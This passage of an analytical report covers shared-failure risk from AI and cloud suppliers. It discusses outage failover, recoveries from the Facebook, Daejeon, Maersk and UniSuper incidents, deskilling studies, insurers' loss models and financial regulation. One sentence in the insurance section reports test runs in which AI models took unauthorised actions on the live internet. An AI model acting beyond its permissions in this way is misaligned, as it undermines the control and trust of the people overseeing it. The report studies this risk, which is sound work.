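That last condition makes the length of a withdrawal hard to predict. Engineers restored AWS as fast as they could, whereas a company that withdraws a dangerous model has good reason to keep it offline until it understands the danger. An outage plan that assumes service will return within a day could fail in that case. A customer might also lose its substitutes at the same time if several companies found the same danger in their models, or if a government ordered them all to act.

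### Failover between AI providers

The timings of the September outage suggest that switching models can help even when several services fail at once, depending on the backup. A business that relied only on Claude was without its usual service for up to two hours and 53 minutes. With ChatGPT as a backup, it would have had neither service for at most 93 minutes, and perhaps only 34. Grok would have shortened the gap by only a few minutes, because it failed almost as soon as Claude did and recovered later. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) raised the possibility that switching does little good in such outages, which seems too pessimistic given these timings.

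A second provider helps far more over a whole quarter. Anthropic's uptime figure for the 90 days to early September implies that Claude's website was down for about 778 minutes. If the 93-minute overlap in September was the only one with ChatGPT, a customer who could switch instantly would have avoided about 88 per cent of that downtime.

The same 93 minutes were about 20 per cent of ChatGPT's downtime. Both fractions exceed the 1 to 10 per cent that reliability engineers commonly assume for β. But a single event can't determine β. Choosing a period that contains a famous overlap makes the estimate too high, while any unnoticed overlaps would make it too low. The companies may also count partial failures differently.

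Real customers can't switch instantly, and Thoughtworks doubts that automatic switching is worth the trouble for everyone, since a company has to keep testing its system with every model it might use. Thoughtworks suggests using the same model through another host instead. This avoids most of the testing and protects against the loss of a data centre, but not against a fault in the model or the developer withdrawing it.

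Customers can sometimes find a substitute from the same provider. Anthropic published what it called an exhaustive list of the models affected in its main September incident, and Claude Sonnet 5 wasn't on it. By 15:25, only two models still had errors. A company that had already tested its work on several Claude models might have continued without switching providers.

Choosing a backup is harder when a service relies on other companies' models. The coding tool Cursor had problems on 3 September, which it blamed on failures of Grok and Claude. An engineer who kept a Claude subscription in case Cursor failed would have lost both.

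Automatic failover can spread a failure. Tauschek warns that programs may overload a shared backup if they all switch to it at once or repeatedly retry failed requests. Agents may also fail halfway through a task. If an agent has sent a payment before its model stops, a second model that restarts the task might send another. Tauschek recommends limits on retries, queues for work that can wait, and saved records of what an agent has finished.

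The effect of such an outage also depends on whether people need the service at the time. During one overlapping outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa told its staff and students that it had observed no direct impact on campus users. An organisation that can't wait for service to return needs a backup that depends less on the big providers. Notebookcheck suggests a small model on the user's own device, which would give worse answers but keep working without an internet connection.

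## Whether recovery has ever failed: lost data, disabled repair tools and lost skill

Most of the cloud and AI outages of 2025 and 2026 ended within a day. The harder tests of the resilience position are cases where engineers lost their repair tools, data disappeared for good, or a company had almost nothing left to rebuild from. People may also gradually forget how to do the work that AI models do for them.

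### Facebook's lost network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for more than seven hours, according to ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis*. Facebook (2021) explains that the outage began during routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity instead cut all of its connections. A program that checks such commands should have blocked it, but the program had a bug.

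An automatic precaution then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries for the addresses of its servers. If one of these sites can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising itself to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when only one site has a bad connection, because the others can answer instead. But the whole backbone was down, so every site withdrew at once, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though they were still running. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compares the view from outside to someone pulling out all the cables together.

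Engineers would normally have corrected the mistake over the network, but it had failed. Their out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their internal tools. (Some of CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem when the servers that held their encryption keys crashed.) Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where security measures delayed them and the routers' settings were hard to change even in person.

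When Facebook restored the backbone, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never practised losing the entire backbone, but the drills were similar enough to prepare it, and its services returned without another widespread failure. AWS's engineers, who had no established procedure for their backlog in October 2025, took much longer to recover.

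This is a clear example of a fault that disabled the means of repairing it, but it delayed recovery only by hours. The machines and data were intact, and staff had a way in that didn't use the network. An organisation that let AI agents administer its servers would similarly need people who could still log in and work without the agents. Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That may be right for a social network, but a hospital or a power company might choose differently.

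### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded in a Daejeon server room of South Korea's National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for much of the national government. Workers were moving the batteries and had not properly cut the power, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*. In all, 709 systems stopped working, including 96 that the fire destroyed.

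The government badly underestimated how long the repair would take. Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea* reports that four days after the fire, the government had restored 91 of the 647 systems it then listed as affected, including 20 of the 36 most essential. Officials had first promised a full recovery in two weeks, but now said it would take at least four. More than 90% of the systems were working by 14 November, and the last came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

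Most of the data survived. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of government officials' work files. The government judged them unrecoverable because nobody had made a backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다* (2026) instead reports that the backup equipment was in the same space as the servers and that copying to a distant site had not worked properly. Either way, no complete copy survived. Some of the files presumably still exist as e-mail attachments or on officials' own computers, but nobody can rebuild the whole collection from those.

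Restoring a service requires a computer to run it as well as a backup of its data. Only 28 of the 647 Daejeon systems had a standby server, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to figures that a member of parliament obtained (The Asia Business Daily, *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, 2025). Officials therefore planned to move the destroyed systems to a branch in Daegu. This explains how the government could have nearly all its data and still wait three months for some services.

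The state kept working during the recovery. Officials reactivated equipment on the building's lower floors and gave priority to the main public website, the self-service machines that issue certificates, and the postal bank. A vice minister said that people could use common services such as resident registration without much confusion, though online services for property sales and social security still had faults. He had reason to sound reassuring, but officials did have many resources for the recovery, including the backups, the Daegu centre and local office staff.

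In September 2026, South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection put the damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times the data centre's own estimate. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the auditors found unlicensed subcontractors had done the battery work. Five months before the fire, an official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, the centre asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. As at Facebook, precautions meant to protect the machines kept away people who could have helped.

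The government is still building the missing protection. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that it plans to run the 76 most important systems at two centres at once, so that they can return within an hour of a disaster. Officials expect the basis for recovering from another large failure to be in place by the end of 2027, more than two years after the fire.

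### Maersk and the server in Lagos

NotPetya, the destructive attack of June 2017, reached its victims through M.E.Doc, a financial program that the Ukrainian government in effect required companies doing business there to use. It therefore began as a common-mode failure, then spread from machine to machine inside each company as a cascade. The attackers were reportedly working for a state and targeting Ukraine.

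The attack entered Maersk, the Danish shipping company that moves about a fifth of the world's shipments, through an office in Odesa. Andrew Powell, who later became the company's head of security, said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that it did most of the damage within seven minutes and destroyed 49,000 laptops. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

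Maersk's most serious loss was Active Directory, the Windows service that records who may log in to which systems. Maersk had many backup copies, but they were online, and NotPetya was built to destroy online backups. The only copy that survived was in Lagos, Nigeria, where a power cut had taken it off the network before the attack. A local administrator removed the hard drive and flew out with it on the company's jet so that engineers could rebuild the rest from it.

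Maersk's executives disagree about how much depended on that drive. Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* quotes Powell calling the attack "an extinction-level event" at one point, and reports his view that the company recovered only because of the drive. Adam Banks, who led the response, told a conference in 2025 that the drive shortened the recovery by up to four weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that the attack had spared the mainframes, the Linux machines and the main storage network, so other backups existed, although the index to them was on an infected server. Banks's version deserves more weight because he was there, while Powell joined a year later. Powell says it took nine days to restore Active Directory. Without the drive, on Banks's figures, it would have taken about five weeks. Maersk might have lost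 many of its customers in that time, but it could still have recovered.

Outside help probably mattered at least as much as the drive. Banks had about 2,000 technology staff. The consultancies Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 more, and he borrowed cloud engineers from companies that the attack had missed. Powell estimates that the attack hit 600 companies and Banks estimates 7,000, either of which is a tiny fraction of the world's companies. If NotPetya had hit most large firms, they would all have needed those 10,000 people in the same week. There were signs of strain even in 2017. Microsoft's chief executive told Banks that his was not the first such call that day, and shops did not have enough USB sticks for the rebuild. Microsoft could break the encryption on infected computers, but only one machine at a time, which was too slow.

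Maersk's internet telephones were dead, so employees organised much of the recovery over WhatsApp on their own phones. WhatsApp could serve as a backup because it did not depend on Maersk's network. But it went down along with Facebook on 4 October 2021, so a company attacked that day would have found it unavailable even if its emergency plans relied on it.

Maersk took three months to return completely to normal, and it permanently lost more than a thousand applications. In the first days of the attack, it could not tell what was in its containers or where to deliver them, and one European retailer risked running out of clothes to sell. The company moved 130,000 fewer containers and put its loss at $250–300 million, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Maersk Posts Loss After Cyberattack*, though Banks now gives $700 million. FedEx, another victim, acknowledged that its subsidiary TNT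 might have permanently lost some customers' package details.

### UniSuper and the deleted cloud

In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted a large part of the computer systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 647,000 members and A$135 billion in investments. Google's staff had used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023 and left one field blank. The tool filled in a one-year term, and the private cloud was deleted automatically when the term ended. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the fund got no warning because Google sends one only when a customer asks for a deletion.

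UniSuper had kept duplicate systems in two places to guard against this kind of loss, but the deletion removed both, as the two companies acknowledged in a joint statement (UniSuper, 2024). One subscription controlled both sites, so the duplicates could protect against a fire or a power failure at one site but not against an instruction that applied to both.

Google's later report says that it deleted only one of the customer's several private clouds, and that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery. People often say instead that Google deleted the whole account and that the customer recovered from a backup at another company. The statement does credit backups with another provider. Each company has an interest in crediting its own precautions, and both kinds of backup probably helped. The outside copy would have been indispensable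 if Google had deleted the whole account.

Members could log in again from 9 May, and all member services were back by 15 May. UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) records that pensions went out as usual and that the investment team kept trading throughout. The fund's chief technology officer later said that it had lost no member data, according to UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025).

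Recovery took two weeks with Google's engineers working around the clock for a single customer, so repairing a thousand such deletions at once would probably have taken far longer. Google says it checked its other private clouds and found none at risk.

The code-hosting company Code Spaces failed to recover from an attack in June 2014. An intruder got into its AWS control panel, demanded money, and deleted most of its data and backups when staff tried to take back control. The company had considered some of those backups offsite, but the intruder could reach them from the same panel. Code Spaces closed, although its customers could move to other companies, and those who had kept copies of their own code still had it.

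### Whether people can still do the work

In all the successful recoveries, people knew how to do at least part of the work without the broken system. UniSuper's staff took requests by telephone, and Korean officials served people at counters. Workers who have used AI for years may no longer be able to work without it. An AI outage can slow people down simply because they have lost a useful tool, and that effect ends when the tool returns. Losing the skill as well would be much more serious, because people would do the work badly throughout the outage and might not recognise a model's mistakes even when it was running.

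At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Part of the recovery may have come from programmers getting around the block, since the use of censorship-evasion tools rose at the same time.

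The same economists got a different result when they studied the ban again with more data. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban. Experienced programmers became less productive, but only on routine tasks. The studies measure the effect of losing a new tool, since ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began and nobody had relied on it long enough to forget how to program.

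Other researchers have used ChatGPT outages as natural experiments, because the causes of the outages are unrelated to users' work. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading declined while ChatGPT was down, and declined more for companies with fresh news, where investors would have the most to read. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to make decisions, but it doesn't show that they couldn't decide without it, since investors who expected the service back within an hour may have just waited.

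The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of about a fifth.

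Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The clinics did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises the detection rate, so this suggests that something else had also changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to a machine that draws a box around anything suspicious, and searched less carefully without it. If so, practice might restore the old rate fairly quickly, but the study did not follow them long enough to show whether it would.

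All of these studies concern the tools and habits of 2021 to 2024. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) adds evidence on people who never learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task that required an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which an engineer would need to do if the AI failed or had written the faulty code. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it do the work. The experiment was small and measured only what people remembered within minutes. It came from Anthropic, which has no obvious interest in finding that AI hinders learning.

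The AI evaluator METR reported in February 2026 that it was having trouble running experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers, because many programmers would not submit tasks they might have to do without AI. This suggests reluctance rather than inability, but people who avoid working without AI will get little practice at doing so.

Experts whose skill has faded can practise, and while some experts remain they can teach others. The loss becomes hard to reverse only when the people who learned the work before AI have retired. It would also be an unusual common-mode failure, because a whole profession could lose the same skill over the same decade without an outage that made anyone notice. Drills would help detect this early. A clinic could work without AI one day a month and compare detection rates, much as Facebook takes a region offline to see what breaks.

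### Breadth and permanent loss

Of the five incidents, only NotPetya was a common-mode failure across many separate organisations. The Daejeon fire hit many ministries and agencies, but they belonged to one government and shared one building. The faults at Facebook, UniSuper and Code Spaces each hit a single company, though Facebook's outage affected people worldwide.

Of these events, NotPetya came closest to causing permanent loss across many organizations. It destroyed data and software at hundreds or thousands of companies in many countries, and some of it was never recovered. But nearly all the world's companies were unaffected and had staff they could lend to the victims. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached more computers but left their data intact. The Daejeon fire permanently destroyed a large collection of files, but 95 of the 96 systems it destroyed had backups. None of these events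 left a society unable to recover, and the one clear failure, Code Spaces, put a single firm out of business.

These records overrepresent successful recoveries, because they come from organisations that survived to write them. Firms that close rarely publish a careful account of why. Maersk spoke openly about its attack, and the World Economic Forum now cites it as an example of how to recover. Powell says NotPetya hit two large American companies harder than Maersk, but he would not name them. News coverage creates the opposite bias, because reporters cover dramatic near-disasters and not the thousands of routine restorations from backup.

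If a failure had ended modern civilisation, nobody would be reading an incident report about it, so the absence of such a report proves nothing. Other countries would notice a failure that ruined one country, so the absence of such failures does count as evidence, but the record is short. If these failures happen at random at a constant rate, and there have been none in 25 years of heavy dependence on networked computers, we can rule out only rates higher than about one every eight years, at 95 per cent confidence. Organisations have depended on foundation models for perhaps three years, and by the same calculation, no failures in that time would be compatible with a rate of one a year.

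## Loss estimates and official assessments

Insurers have to prepare for failures too rare to show up in 25 years of records, because a single event that struck thousands of their customers could bankrupt them. They have few real examples, so they imagine an event and calculate what it would cost. Central banks and regulators also reason mostly from imagined events when they warn about AI. These estimates help show who would lose what, but the people who make them usually have to assume how fast everyone would recover.

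### How insurers model a shared outage

To estimate the losses from a supplier's failure, an insurer chooses an event, counts the customers who depend on the supplier, and assumes how long each will go without it. It then multiplies those times by the loss per hour or day and works out how much of the total its policies cover. *Cloud Down* (2018), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, sets out this method in unusual detail. It calculates the losses to 12.4 million American businesses if a big cloud provider failed in all its regions at once.

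In Lloyd's and AIR's main scenario, customers regain service at different times between the third and the sixth day of the outage. No comparable outage had happened. They drew on records of 74 outages at four providers from 2009 to 2015. The longest lasted three and a half days, and the two that hit every region each lasted less than half a day.

An insurer can use a provider's market share to estimate how many of its customers a failure would affect, but its customers may not resemble the market. AIR tested this with Dyn, which had about 4 per cent of the DNS market. Only about a fifth of random groups of 100 companies had exactly four Dyn users, and about as many groups had six or more. An insurer can avoid this error if it knows which suppliers its customers use, but few insurers asked their customers for this information.

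AIR estimated a company's daily loss by multiplying its daily sales, the share of sales its industry makes electronically, and its gross profit margin. Manufacturers made 60.9 per cent of their sales electronically, so a manufacturer with daily sales of $1 million and a gross margin of 30 per cent would lose about $183,000 for each full day without its cloud.

In an example from Lloyd's, service returns after five days. The company gets a backup plan working after two days, which cuts its daily loss by 40 per cent, and needs one more day after service returns to get back to normal. It loses the equivalent of 4.1 full days: two whole days, three at 60 per cent, and 0.3 for the last day. The model assumes that manufacturers can sell from stock for the first 12 hours, which reduces the loss to 3.6 days, or about $658,000. A policy with a further 12-hour waiting period would pay for 3.1 of those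 days, or about $566,000. But only about a fifth of manufacturers this size had cyber insurance, so on average insurers would pay about 17 per cent of the loss.

For the whole country, the model gives losses of $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion if one of the three largest providers fails for three to six days. Verisk, which owns AIR, put a 95 per cent confidence interval of $11 billion to $19 billion around the $14.7 billion estimate. Insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, about a fifth of the losses. Parametrix later estimated a similar share for the CrowdStrike outage, with insurance covering 10 to 20 per cent of the largest companies' losses.

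The recovery figures are the weakest part of the model for judging resilience. AIR assumed that half of smaller companies and 80 per cent of large ones would get a backup working within a week, whether the largest provider failed or the fifteenth largest. But a company's backup may be another cloud, and if AWS failed, the other providers would need about 35 per cent more capacity to take all its customers. The model doesn't include the wait for that capacity, so it probably underestimates the harm from the largest failures compared with smaller ones.

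Lloyd's also says that losing several clouds together always costs a company less than the combined cost of losing each one alone. Its example is an office program and an internal network that staff need together, so losing the second adds little to the cost once the first has gone. The rule is wrong when a company keeps a second cloud in case the first fails, because losing either one costs it little but losing both can stop all its work.

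### Bigger and smaller scenarios

In July 2026, Parametrix, which sells outage insurance, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated what UK companies would lose if one AWS region failed for 24 hours (Parametrix, 2026). They counted only companies that use the region directly. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies had earlier estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, according to Carrier Management (2023).

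| Imagined event | Who bears the loss | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three largest clouds fails for 3–6 days | US businesses | $6.9–14.7 billion |
| A cloud ranked 10th to 15th fails for 3–6 days | US businesses | $1.1–2.1 billion |
| AWS's Dublin region fails for 24 hours | UK businesses | £1 billion |
| AWS's northern Virginia region fails for 24 hours | UK businesses | £650 million |
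| Attack on a major payments system | World economy, over five years | $3.5 trillion |

Parametrix announced that more than 60 per cent of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions. Computer Weekly reports that the true share is 11 per cent, and that it reaches 64 per cent only when companies are weighted by revenue. Most UK companies could therefore keep working through such an outage, but many of the largest could not.

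The payments figure is the most alarming, but it is less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in five years. Damage on that scale would amount to a serious recession in some countries, but not a collapse. Lloyd's calculates such losses against a forecast of economic growth, so the estimate assumes that the economy keeps functioning and grows more slowly. It therefore can't be used to judge whether an attack might stop the economy from recovering.

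The scenario shows that insurance could not pay for the recovery. Insurers collected about $9.2 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2022, and the hypothetical loss is about 380 times as large. Governments would have to provide most of the money, but recovery would also require engineers and spare computers, which money alone does not supply.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a report in The Information that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers want the exclusions only as an option. AIG, for example, obtained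 permission for one but says it has no plans to use it.

Most of the claims behind this retreat by insurers are lawsuits over copyright, defamation, discrimination or bad advice, not losses from many companies failing together. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer that can't predict the size of a typical claim can't set a sensible premium, even if claims are rare.

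Shared models add a separate difficulty for insurers, because one failure can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000 because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and almost never more than $13 million. If all the losses come from one model that has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing every customer, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must pay $1 billion in the year the model fails. Each customer faces the same risk in both cases, but an insurer could reasonably sell the first kind of cover and refuse the second.

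The exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers fear correlated losses and lack data, but not that such losses are likely. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in 2025 and said that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data", according to CSIS. The Geneva Association, the industry's research body, judged that AI clearly fails three of the nine usual tests of insurability. Two of these concern the largest possible loss and how much less the insurer knows than the customer. CSIS names the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

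Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, made a similar argument in June 2026 in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, which discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Insurers need to know how a model fails, but most tests only score models on fixed tasks, according to Global Reinsurance. Failures are even harder to assess when outsiders cannot test the model. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock said, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. He added that insurers might then charge everyone extra for the uncertainty.

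Gallagher Re's argument would hold even for a perfectly safe model. Better access might also help less than Pocock suggests. CSIS reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. These tests measured bad behaviour independently, but an insurer would still have to guess how often customers recreate the test conditions and how much each incident would cost.

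CSIS argues that correlated losses from AI are worse than those from ordinary software because a break-in at one company using ordinary software doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same programs. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage are strong evidence against that contrast, since they show that ordinary software can cause correlated losses too. Insurers kept selling cover for ordinary software, but with low limits. The new specialist AI policies also have limits, which range from $25 million to $50 million per customer.

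Governments have promised to pay the largest losses from risks that private insurers would not cover alone. The United States did this for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain arranged a terrorism scheme in 1993. CSIS wants a similar promise for AI. This outside financial help would keep insurers solvent after a shared failure, but it would be harder to run than the nuclear scheme because a faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of companies instead of one obvious accident.

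### How traders could sell together

Finance has been studied more than any other sector, partly because financial firms can harm one another within minutes. Suppose ten funds own the same shares, and the market can absorb £300 million of sales a day without a large fall in price. If each fund sells £100 million on a different day, the price doesn't fall much. If all ten respond to the same news by following the same model's recommendation to sell, they offer £1 billion at once and the price drops. Other funds may have rules or loans that force them to sell when prices fall. Their sales push the price down further, and the common-mode failure becomes a cascade.

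Official bodies have warned about the risks of shared AI models and suppliers for several years. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, published an assessment of AI in April 2025. It warned that traders using similar models could take similar positions and act alike under stress. It also said that banks could misjudge the same borrowers if a widely used model had a weakness, and that firms might be unable to replace an important AI supplier quickly if it failed.

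The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed shared suppliers and correlated trading among its main concerns in November 2024. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote in its 2024 annual report that reliance on the same algorithms could worsen herding, runs and forced sales. These institutions largely repeat one another's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be.

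In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2024, British financial firms said that only 2 per cent of their uses of AI made decisions entirely without people. The three most common suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers that firms named. Firms were therefore already sharing suppliers a fair amount, but very few of their uses of AI could trigger sales automatically. Firms have adopted AI agents since then, so the 2 per cent figure may well be out of date.

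Markets have also fallen suddenly and recovered. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, cite the 12.4 per cent one-day fall in a Japanese share index in August 2024 as an example of algorithms reacting together. A simpler explanation is that investors who had borrowed yen at low interest rates had to sell. Most of the fall reversed the next day, but investors who sold at the bottom kept their losses. Exchanges can pause trading and central banks can lend or buy assets, so finance has outside help that hospitals lack.

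### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested language models in a classic herding experiment. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset of unknown value. Each gets a private clue to the value and sees the earlier trades. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and copying the others. In the basic version, herding is usually a mistake because the price already reflects the earlier trades.

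The models followed their own clues more often than people did in the original experiment, so they herded less. This suggests that AI advice could make some bubbles less likely. But when Hansen and Lee instructed the models to maximise profit in situations where copying increases profit, the models did herd.

The result is reassuring about cascades but provides little evidence about common-mode failures, because the experimenters gave each trader a separate clue. Firms that use the same model to read the same news may all start with the same clue, and can then all sell at the same moment without copying each other. Kim and colleagues' finding that different models often choose the same wrong answer is more relevant to that danger, although they tested exam questions, not trades.

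How similarly AI models trade probably depends a great deal on their instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira ran simulated markets in which language models followed the strategies he gave them, such as buying shares that were cheap or rising. One model could produce varied trades if real firms give it different strategies, but using several models might not add much variety if firms mostly give them the same one.

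### An estimate from fund holdings

Meng and Chen go further than the official warnings by estimating the size of the losses. They calculate that AI could make extreme market losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. A 10 per cent loss, for example, would grow to between 11.8 and 15.4 per cent.

Their data are real and extensive. Large American investment managers have to report their shareholdings every quarter, and Meng and Chen used 99.5 million of these entries from 10,957 managers between 2013 and 2024. But the filings list what a manager owned, not whether AI chose it. Nobody observed a crash that AI made 18 or 54 per cent worse. That range comes from a formula:

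amplification = 1 / (1 − r), where r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ (phi) is the share of investors who use AI, and ρ is the correlation between their signals. β measures how strongly their predictions affect the values they predict, and is different from the β used for shared failures. λ′ (lambda prime) measures how far a trade moves the price. If r is 0.35, each dollar of initial loss causes another 35 cents of losses, which cause another 12 cents, and so on, for a total of about $1.54.

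Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70 from a trend towards similar portfolios, ρ at 0.60 from how closely the returns of AI-using managers resemble one another, and β at 0.28 from how slowly prices return to their underlying values. Each estimate depends on an interpretation that the data can't confirm. For instance, portfolios can become more alike because managers follow the same index, and most of the period studied came before anyone used a foundation model to manage money. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their estimate of β does not establish cause and effect.

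Multiplying the three estimates gives about 0.12. For r to then fall between 0.15 and 0.35, λ′ has to lie between about 0.78 and 0.34, so the final range depends heavily on the price effect of trades. Meng and Chen say that AI makes markets shallower, meaning that a trade moves the price more. But in their equations, more AI makes λ′ smaller, which by their own definition means a deeper market.

The researchers report one test that could have contradicted their theory that shared signals, rather than debt, cause the trouble. If they are right, the returns of managers who use AI should be about as similar in a crisis as in calm markets, whereas if debt is the cause, those returns should spread out in a crisis. The spread grew by 8 per cent for managers who use AI, which could be chance, and by 41 per cent for the others. This fits the theory, but the researchers note that the test is weak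 because it relies on quarterly data and few crises.

Meng and Chen also assume that people's judgement fades while they rely on AI, and prove that investors may then fail to return to their old methods even after the pressure to use AI has eased. This would explain how a monoculture could become hard to leave, but it depends on the assumption about skill, and the evidence that experts lose skill this way is still limited. The 18 to 54 per cent range is best read as an illustration of what would happen if the model were right, and even its upper end describes a worse crash rather than a permanent one.

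### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts review research for about 30 governments, covers the whole economy. Its first edition, published in January 2025, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure, which warned that a fault in one widely used system could disrupt several sectors at once.

The 2026 edition's chapter on systemic risks deals mainly with jobs and human autonomy. The experts also discuss resilience, which they describe, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as resisting, absorbing and recovering from harm. They find little evidence so far on which measures work. They review existing studies and do not themselves measure how often models fail together. Their caution is still informative, because a review of this size would probably have found good evidence of unrecoverable shared failures if any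 existed.

### Rules for critical suppliers

European and British lawmakers have acted on the assumption that a shared supplier can endanger the financial system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors inspect critical suppliers, recommend changes and fine those that don't cooperate. In November 2025, the supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Bloomberg.

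The act also requires banks and other financial firms to test their important systems every year, and the largest must let testers attack their live systems at least once every three years. Firms must have a plan for leaving each supplier that supports an important function, and must keep a record of that supplier's subcontractors. These records could reveal that a firm depends indirectly on a model, which a list of vendors would not show.

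British regulators have had similar powers since January 2025, but they can use them only on suppliers the Treasury has designated. A designated supplier would have to test each year whether it could keep important services running through severe disruption, and rehearse its response with customers. When Parliament's Treasury Committee examined AI in finance in January 2026, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee urged it to designate the main AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

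Neither regime excludes companies that develop AI models, but the EU's November 2025 list included no specialist developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can oversee some models indirectly through AWS, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to them. But the rules deal mostly with keeping services running and secure, so they suit a data-centre failure much better than a model that stays online but makes the same errors in assessing loans at fifty banks.

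Most of the required tests also examine one company at a time. Fifty banks could each pass by planning to move to the same second provider, which might have room for only five of them. The Treasury Committee asked the regulators to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. If the regulators also simulated every bank losing the same model on the same day, they could find out how many of the backup plans would work at the same time.
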